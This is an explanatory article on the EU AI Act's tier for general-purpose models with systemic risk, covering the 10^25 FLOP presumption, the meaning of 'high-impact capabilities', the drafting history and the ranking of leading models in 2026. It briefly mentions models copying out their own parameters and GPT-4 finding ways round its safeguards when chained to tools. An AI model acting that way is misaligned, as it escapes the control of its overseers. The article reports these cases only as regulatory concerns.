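# High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 FLOP presumption in the EU AI Act

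## How the AI Act singles out models with systemic risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission describes it on its *AI Act* page as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use, and its rules for them depend on how they are used. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and leaves most other software alone.

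Chapter V instead regulates the models underneath the products, whatever anyone later builds on them. It has two tiers. Companies that offer ordinary general-purpose models must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short) must also look for large-scale dangers in those models and reduce them. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises both groups.

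### General-purpose AI models

A model is the trained part of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A model becomes a system when someone adds the remaining components, such as a user interface. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* take this distinction from the Act's recitals. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models.

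The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before any release on the market.

Many developers have to check whether their models show significant generality, which is hard to do. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "the Guidelines", provided a rule of thumb. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription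 model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both criteria but is not general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would still be general-purpose if it handled a wide range of tasks. The Guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out.

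The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A developer that offers a model to customers in the EU is a provider even if it is based elsewhere, such as in the United States or China.

### Two tiers of duties

Articles 53 and 54 apply to providers of general-purpose models generally. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. For models under a free and open-source licence, the Act waives the documentation and representative requirements, but providers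 must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page gives them in full:

- Evaluation. The provider tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- Risk assessment and mitigation. The provider looks for systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, traces their sources and reduces them.
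- Incident reports. The provider keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures.
- Cybersecurity. The provider protects both the model and the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

In the Guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities. Providers must therefore begin assessing risks well before release and continue for as long as the model is in use. The Commission also interprets "serious incidents" to include the theft of a model's parameters and the model copying its own parameters out. The open-source waiver does not apply in this tier. Providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice, or by other means if they convince the Commission that those are adequate.

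The idea of systemic risk justifies the heavier obligations. The Act ties this risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, roughly the abilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the many products built on one model.

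### Three ways into the upper tier

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk under either of two conditions, one of which has a presumption attached. In practice, this means a model can be classified in three ways.

**Having high-impact capabilities.** A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to establish this, and leaves the Commission to specify them in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The provider's extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, even without an official decision.

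If a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A provider can learn this before training starts, because developers reserve computing power for large runs in advance. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers the case.

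The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. In that case, the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

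The three routes differ greatly in practical importance. Unless a delegated act adds other benchmarks, only computation can trigger the duty to notify. This happens when a model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP, or when someone modifies an existing systemic-risk model with a large enough amount of further training. In its questions and answers on the Guidelines, the European Commission calls the capability condition the "compute threshold condition", although the condition contains no number.

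The capability test compares models with each other, so its standard rises whenever the best models improve, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. An older model may therefore remain above the threshold long after better models have overtaken it, and an efficient new model may match the most capable models of its time while staying below the threshold.

### FLOP and training compute

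A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which computers store as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into training a model, which the Act calls the "cumulative amount of computation". It is different from FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second.

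Developers can estimate it without counting each step. For large dense transformers, language models in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the Guidelines give a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, takes about four.

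Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the threshold, and the provider might think that it has escaped. But the count is cumulative, and under the Act's recital 111 it takes in fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main run. Suppose that 1 trillion of those 15 trillion tokens were text that another model of the same size wrote for the purpose, and that the provider generated 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing text takes only forward passes, about two operations per parameter and token:

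2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The discarded nine-tenths also count, because the provider needed them to find the tenth it kept. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act now presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The European Commission lets providers exclude the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to run tests that only measure the model or failed experiments that taught the staff something but produced nothing that went into the model, and to train a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For these models, P in the formula should be the number of parameters used per token, because counting all of them would make the estimate far too high.

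A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its examples, 10,000 of these chips would need about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Guidelines also give the example of an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Training it took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to make it general-purpose under the rule of thumb but only about one twenty-seventh of the 10^25 threshold.

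Compute estimates are inexact, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually have used 1.17 × 10^25. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must therefore keep tracking the compute they actually use, during training and afterwards.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The rules for general-purpose models arrived in stages:

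- On 2 August 2025 the duties began to apply, in both tiers. From the same day the Commission could designate models and rule on providers' objections.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
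- By 2 August 2027 providers must bring into line the models that they had placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

For the year in between, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Its enforcement powers have since taken effect on schedule, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an updated version of a model from before August 2025 appears to share the 2027 deadline for older models, even if the update is recent.

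The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

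The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, as its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still contains the 10^25 figure and has none of the labels the Commission uses to mark Omnibus changes. In Article 3, the Omnibus rewrote the definition of safety components and added two definitions for smaller companies, but it kept the 2024 wording of the definition of high-impact capabilities.

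## What the law means by high-impact capabilities

According to the European Commission's page of definitions, Article 3(64) describes high-impact capabilities as those which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Omnibus did not change this definition. It contains no number or date and does not mention harm, so much depends on how one interprets its wording.

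### The words of the definition

Under the "match or exceed" standard, a model only has to equal the best existing models, so a provider that catches up with the leader takes on the same duties. The leader also qualifies, because every model matches itself. Read literally, the phrase excludes a model that comes close to the best without equalling them. The definition leaves open whether a model must equal the best in everything, on balance, or in a single field.

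"Recorded" limits the comparison to results that somebody has observed. The word applies only to the leading models, so a new model has to match what people have measured in them, whatever else they might be able to do. This makes the test workable, but the record is always incomplete. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. (Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide interpretation but create no duties.) If testers discover, six months after a leading model's release, that it can find software flaws nobody had asked it to look for, the recorded standard rises even though no model has changed.

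The Act does not give a date for "most advanced", so the standard could be fixed at the most advanced models of 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, or it could move as models improve. The Commission interprets it as moving. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". That fits Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to keep its thresholds in line with the state of the art. The Act does not list the models that set the standard.

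The term is misleading because its definition does not require any impact. A model with three customers would have high-impact capabilities if it was as capable as the most advanced models. The requirement of impact appears only in the next definition, that of systemic risk.

### From capabilities to systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. "Specific to" is difficult to interpret, but on a strict reading it covers only risks that weaker models do not pose.

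Kutterer, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, examines which risks such a reading would still cover. OpenAI's list of risks for GPT-4, published with the model in 2023, had about a dozen entries, including false statements, bias, disinformation, weapons proliferation and threats to privacy. Researchers had already identified most of them in smaller models. The one new observation was that GPT-4, when users chained it to other tools, could find risky alternatives to things that its safeguards blocked. Kutterer asks whether all the familiar risks would fall outside the definition, even if they later became systemic.

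"Specific" risks are probably not limited to those that only the most capable models can cause, judging by the harms listed on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. These include help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. They also include discriminatory content, disinformation and harm to privacy, which much weaker models can cause. The recital also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach (how widely people use it), so they come in degrees. It makes more sense to count a risk as "specific" to high-impact capabilities if frontier capabilities create it or make it substantially worse.

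This dispute affects what providers must look for, but it has little effect on which models enter the upper tier, because Article 51(1)(a) makes the capabilities sufficient on their own. Nobody has to show that the model affects the market or that anyone can foresee harm from it. On this basis, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes a way to identify models with high-impact capabilities from their benchmark scores alone. The study appears in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The capabilities are not necessary, though, since the Commission can also designate other models.

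### Fact, presumption and conclusion

It is easy to confuse three statements about a model:

- It has high-impact capabilities. This is a fact about the model, which tests could in principle establish.
- The Act presumes that it has them. This is a rule of evidence, which depends on training compute and not on anything the model can do.
- It presents systemic risk. This is a legal conclusion, and the duties of Article 55 follow from it.

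Each can be true without the others. Suppose that a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, but poor data leaves it far less capable than the best models. The Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities even though it does not.

The Act's wording blurs the difference between presuming high-impact capabilities and presuming systemic risk. Article 51(2) presumes only that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(1)(a) then classifies a model with those capabilities as one with systemic risk. Recital 111 skips the first step and presumes from the compute figure that the model is one "with systemic risks". The difference matters to a company that has a model just above the threshold and good evidence that it trails the leading models. If the presumption concerns capabilities, this evidence is directly relevant. If it concerns systemic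 risk, the company may also have to argue about how harmful its model could be. The article is the binding text, so the narrower presumption should prevail.

Finally, a model can have the capabilities without presenting the risk. For example, a model might match the best models overall even though its developer kept dangerous biology and hacking techniques out of the training data. Article 51(1)(a) would still place it in the upper tier, but the provider would have the right to argue that its model is an exception. According to Kutterer's account of the 2023 deal, the provider must show that the model does not actually present the systemic risks typical of models that meet the criteria. Kutterer suggests that negotiators included this right because they knew little about the risks unique to highly capable models. The right would make little sense if having the capabilities always meant presenting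 the risk.

### Whether the definition is circular

In a guide for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, write that the definition of systemic risk "appears circular" at first glance. Kutterer calls the Act's definitions "tautologically structured". The complaint can be put in five steps:

1. A model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities.
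2. It has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models.
3. So it enters the tier because of its rank among models.
4. Rank does not show how dangerous a model is. If every model in the world were harmless, the best would still qualify. If every model were dangerous, the weaker ones would escape.
5. The definition of systemic risk does not supply the missing level of danger, because it identifies the risk by means of the same capabilities.

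It follows that no level of danger appears anywhere in the test.

The conclusion is correct, but "circular" is not quite the right word for it. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(64) defines those in terms of the most advanced models, without referring back to risk. The problem is that this last definition ranks models against each other. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, which is an absolute measure, but the drafters did not use it to decide which models enter the tier.

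Lee and Chaudhry use the harms listed in Article 3(65) and recital 110 to fill in what the definition of high-impact capabilities leaves out. The list tells providers of models with systemic risk what to look for, but it does not help decide which models belong in that category, because whether a model matches the most advanced models does not depend on the listed harms.

A better reply is to defend the ranking itself. Recital 111 states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and recital 110 that they grow with capabilities. These statements would equally support a fixed capability threshold. Justifying a threshold that moves with the best models also requires believing that unknown risks arise from the newest capabilities. Neither recital states this plainly, although recital 111 comes close when it notes that people understand a model better after release. The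 European Commission states it in its 2024 answers, which say that the most advanced models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art.

The reasoning behind this is sound up to a point. Users, testers and attackers have had months or years to explore the abilities of older models, so people know roughly what harm those abilities can do. A new ability has no such history, and legislators cannot specify the dangerous level in advance if nobody knows where it lies. Several of the duties in Article 55, such as testing the model, tracing its risks and reporting incidents, are ways of finding out where that level is.

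But the argument supports "exceed" better than "match". When the first model with a new ability is released, its risks are much less well understood than those of the fifth such model a year later, even if the fifth has different safeguards. Poorly understood risks are also not the only reason to regulate. A model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon can still do so after better models have overtaken it. The lowering of barriers to weapons development, one of recital 110's examples, is a danger of this kind because it depends on what a model can do rather than how it compares with other models.

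Kutterer's review of GPT-4 also counts against the reply, though weakly. It found only one new kind of risk despite a large advance in capability, but familiar risks can become far more serious as models improve, and counting kinds of risk would not show that.

Google, which stood to be regulated, made arguments that supported both sides during the negotiations. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) objected that capabilities "remain different from risk". A less capable model might be more dangerous if someone used it in a sensitive field or with bad intentions, or if its developer released it in a form that let users remove the safety filters. But Google also wanted the law to address "new risks that relate to new capabilities", and argued that very capable models stand out because they have new capabilities.

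Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. A car passes or fails a crash test by a fixed standard, regardless of how other cars perform. Article 3(64) instead measures a model against the most advanced models, whatever their capabilities. This relative standard is defensible while nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, but it becomes harder to defend as people learn what that level is.

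### How negotiators arrived at the wording

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not deal with general-purpose AI. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models, the usual name at the time for large models with many uses. The upper tier emerged that autumn, when Spain held the Council's presidency and led its negotiations with the Parliament.

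The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue*, a presidency note of 17 October 2023, outlined extra duties for "very capable foundation models". It defined these as models that surpassed the state of the art of their day and had abilities that might "not yet be fully understood". This test was stricter than the final one, since matching the best models would not have been enough.

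The note also contained most of the mechanisms now in Article 51. Nobody yet had tools to measure or predict such capabilities, so the presidency suggested training compute as a proxy. The compute threshold would correspond to the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. The provider of a model above the threshold could rebut the presumption that it had such capabilities, and a new EU office could, in exceptional cases, add a model below the threshold.

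The term "high-impact" appeared within weeks. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish proposal of 7 November that would have required adversarial testing of "high-impact" foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that France and Germany were among the governments opposing separate tiers. By 1 December, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023), France, Germany and Italy were calling for "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, while the Commission and the Spanish presidency backed two tiers.

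The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a second presidency note dated 28 November, contains the sentence that became Article 3(64) almost word for word. By then, the standard had dropped from surpassing the state of the art to matching it. The point about ignorance had moved into a separate definition, which described systemic-risk models as having high-impact capabilities "as outputs may not be known and understood" at the time of development and release. The final Article 3 omits that definition, so the binding text keeps the ranking of models against the state of the art without the best reason for it.

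The November draft also set a different compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the final figure. Under the draft, a model was also presumed to belong in the upper tier on reach alone if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Key4biz's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) summarises the political agreement that negotiators reached on 8 and 9 December 2023, and describes "high impact" models as having "performance well above the average". This description is not the legal test. A model can perform far above the average and still trail the most advanced models, so a rule based on the average would cover many more models.

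The agreement lowered the compute figure to 10^25 and removed reach as a separate ground for classifying a model. Recital 111 still partly reflects the earlier plan, since it would treat a model as presenting systemic risks if it had either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. Article 51(1) does not include the second condition.

The definition of systemic risk changed slightly after the December agreement. In the version Kutterer quotes from that agreement, a risk needed a significant market impact due to reach "and" actual or foreseeable negative effects. The final Article 3(65) replaces "and" with "or", so a risk can qualify because of its potential harm even if few people use the model. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

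### The missing threshold in Article 51(3)

The drafting history also helps to explain why the final text of Article 51(3) refers to a threshold in paragraph 1 when there is none. Under Article 51(3), as given on the European Commission's page, the Commission must amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" when technology makes this necessary. Paragraph 2 contains the 10^25 figure, but paragraph 1 contains only the capability condition and the Commission's power to designate.

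In the Council of the European Union's draft of 28 November, the corresponding clause referred to "the thresholds listed in the paragraphs above". This was accurate because the two paragraphs immediately above it contained the figures of 10^26 FLOP and 10,000 business users. A later draft, reproduced on Algolia's *Article 52a* page, no longer has the paragraph on business users but still refers to "the paragraphs above", although only one of them contained a number. The final Act says "paragraphs 1 and 2" instead. This looks like an editing error in which someone replaced a vague reference with a precise one without checking what it pointed to.

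Reading the words as deliberate is hard to defend. The threshold in paragraph 1 would then be the level of the most advanced models, and the Commission could replace that moving level with a fixed score through a delegated act. But the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and the test for entering the upper tier seems essential. The Commission's own list of the parts of the Act it can adapt includes only one threshold for general-purpose models, the one that triggers the presumption. The Commission's power to add benchmarks concerns how to measure the capabilities and leaves the definition unchanged.

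## Which models count as the most advanced

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines name the models that count as the most advanced, so anyone applying the capability test must first choose this reference set. Depending on the choice, the test could capture one model or several dozen. A broader set is easier to match and brings in more models, so a provider that hopes to stay out of the upper tier would prefer a small set of strong models.

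### Four readings of the phrase

Article 3(64) refers to "models" in the plural, which counts against the narrowest reading, that the standard is the single best model at the time. It would also be odd for the law to create a whole tier of duties for one model and its occasional equals. Moreover, there is often no single best model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests, and six models led at least one of them. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, came first overall but led only three tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 12 points behind overall but still led one, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

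The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar split on this index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164.

The plural "models" fits a leading group better than a single leader, and the European Commission also describes the test in terms of a group. Paragraph 38 of its Guidelines treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which makes little sense if there is only one. It is harder to determine where the group ends. If matching any member is enough to join, the weakest member sets the standard. Once a model joins by matching that member, a slightly weaker model may roughly match the new one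 and join too. Without a fixed lower limit, the group could keep extending down the ranking in this way. The Commission could limit the group to a set number of models, such as the top five or, as some experts advise, the top 10 to 20, or it could limit how far a member's capabilities may fall below the leader's.

The Commission could also pick one well-known model and count every model at or above its level as most advanced. One of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its reference model. A provider can run the same tests on both models to see whether its own qualifies, and competitors' new releases don't change the result. But the threshold stays at a fixed level of capability until someone replaces the reference model, even as newer models improve. A reference model therefore works best to mark the lower edge of the leading group, provided that the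 Commission keeps updating it.

The fourth reading groups models by modality, the kind of material a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or sound. It comes from Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation and is reproduced in Springflod's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Under point (d), the Commission is to consider the "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities "for each modality". The point also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. On this reading, the best video generator in the world would have high-impact capabilities even if it could not hold a conversation.

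The annex shows that the drafters considered modalities, but it governs designation, where the Commission weighs several factors and gives reasons. Article 3(64) compares models with the most advanced general-purpose models, without dividing them by modality. The Guidelines also treat language as special, because no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A model that only reads and writes DNA might not be general-purpose. Grouping models by modality is useful when the Commission wants to designate a particular model, but under the automatic test it would bring in the leading model in every narrow field, even if that model were harmless.

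### The leading models of late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of the models at the top of current rankings, but the rankings disagree about the order. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's new Gemini 4 Neon slightly above Carbon. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested that index's top two models and four others.

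Other measures rank different models first. On Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking for 16 to 22 November with 1527 points. Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. These figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cautions that the votes measure what users like rather than what models can do. No OpenAI model was in the text top ten, although Arena lists a new model only once it has enough votes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering.

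So the single best model could come from any of the three companies. Wider readings bring in more models, and eventually the Chinese ones:

| Reading | Ranking | Models in the set | Best Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best | Intelligence Index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Out |
| Single best | Arena text votes | Gemini 4 Carbon | Out |
| Top four | Intelligence Index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 | Out |
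| Top ten | Arena text votes | Six Claude models, three Gemini models, Meta's Muse Wonder | Out |
| Top 30 | Arena text votes | Those ten and 20 more | Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are in |
| At or above Claude Haiku 5.5 | Intelligence Index, October | All models with 36 points or more | Kimi K3.1 Pro is in, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 are out |
| At or above GPT-4o | Epoch AI's index, mid-2026 | Dozens | In |

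If GPT-4o were the reference, "most advanced" would now describe nearly every serious model on sale. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 129 points. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 153. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's August 2025 flagship, has 141.

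Distance from the leader does not give a firm cutoff either. On the October figures, a margin of 10 points would include Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 against the leader's 58. A margin of 12 would add Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46, but only a margin of 26 would include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Which models fall within a margin also depends on the choice of tests. In the previous version of the same index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, and when Artificial Analysis changed the tests, the gap grew to 12. Under a legal rule with a margin of, say, 5 points, that change could have removed the best Chinese model from the group even though the model itself was the same.

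The gap can also be measured in time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, roughly where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so that lag is a rough estimate. If the Commission used a reference model always about six months old, GLM-5.3 would be a borderline case in cybersecurity.

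Mistral, the French developer, is further from the frontier on this evidence. It had no model in Arena's top ten for text or web development in mid-November. In October, no model with released weights scored above 32 on the Intelligence Index, so any open-weight Mistral model in the ranking scored 32 or lower. Mistral's latest model would probably count as one of the most advanced only if the reference were as old as GPT-4o.

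### A standard that moves, and the date of comparison

In paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the European Commission rejects a "fixed level of capabilities" and expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". It is unclear how risks fit into a test that only ranks models. The Commission may mean that it would consider risk when deciding which models count as the most advanced, but it does not elaborate in the Guidelines.

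The standard for the most advanced models can change within weeks, so the assessment needs a fixed date. Under paragraph 39, when a provider contests the compute presumption, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index on 27 October, but three models had overtaken it by 17 November. A model scoring 50 points would have been 8 points behind the leader in October and at least 12 behind three weeks later.

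When a provider notifies the Commission before training a model, the Commission has to compare the model's forecast results with the actual results of today's models. If the frontier rises in the meantime, the new model will look more advanced than it will be on release, which makes it more likely to be regulated. Waiting until release would give a more accurate comparison, but the provider would not know during training whether the extra duties already applied.

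Paragraph 39 gives no guidance for a model below the compute threshold, because its provider has nothing to notify. Article 51(1)(a) applies from the moment a model has the capabilities, so the most natural approach is to compare it with the most advanced models at any given time. Such a model would normally have to improve to enter the tier, but it could also enter without improving if the models used for comparison became less capable.

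### When one company leaps ahead

If the single best model were the standard, one company's technical success would help its rivals escape their duties. If a company released a model so far ahead that competitors needed a year to catch up, every other model would stop meeting the standard that day, even though those models were as capable as before. The compute presumption would keep many of them in the upper tier at first, but their providers would now have excellent evidence against it.

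If a new model leaps far ahead, whether older models still count as the most advanced depends on how the leading group is defined. If the group is the top five models, four of the older ones stay in. If it includes only models within a certain distance of the leader, the older ones all drop out. If models are compared with a fixed reference model, none drops out, at least until the Commission updates the reference. Separate groups for each modality would limit the effect, because a leap in language models would not change the standard for video generators.

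One model rarely leads for long. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. But a model can lead by a wide margin in one kind of work. IT之家 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% in Arena's November ranking of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and that the next two models scored 19.1% and 18.3%. A group limited to models within five percentage points of the leader would have included only Claude Fable 5.2.

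### When the best model disappears

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5, one of the world's best models, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, but only for a set of US organisations. The government then lifted its export controls, and Anthropic planned to start restoring wider access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

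If only models on offer count, the standard may have fallen during the 19 days when Fable 5 was withdrawn, by an amount that depends on the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 1818 on its most heavily weighted test, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638. The withdrawal would have changed almost nothing on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were level at about 161. If the standard is the single best model on the Artificial Analysis test, the runner-up would have gained high-impact capabilities on 12 June and lost them in July without any change to the model. A standard based on a leading group would hardly have moved, because the group's lower edge does not depend on the leader unless the rule measures distance from the top. A standard based on a reference model lower in the ranking would not have changed.

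The word "recorded" can be read to include withdrawn models, since their test results remain after a company switches them off. Artificial Analysis kept Fable 5 in first place while noting that nobody could use it. Counting withdrawn models keeps the standard steady and prevents a government or a company from changing other providers' duties by withdrawing a product. Providers that have already rebutted the presumption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind its decision change substantially. If withdrawn models did not count, these providers could have to do so whenever a leading competitor left the market.

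The approach is limited in practice because nobody outside the company can run new tests on a withdrawn model. The model's existing results become outdated along with the benchmarks. This hardly matters for the first few weeks, and after a year newer models will probably have surpassed the withdrawn one.

### Models outside the EU market, restricted models and laboratory models

A model that a company sells only in the United States should still count among the most advanced. The Act imposes duties only on providers that supply the EU market, but this limits who must comply, not which models can set the standard. Article 3(64) does not mention the Union market, although the next definition, that of systemic risk, does. If models sold only elsewhere were excluded, an American company's decision not to sell in Europe would lower the standard and, oddly, bring more of the models sold there into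 the upper tier.

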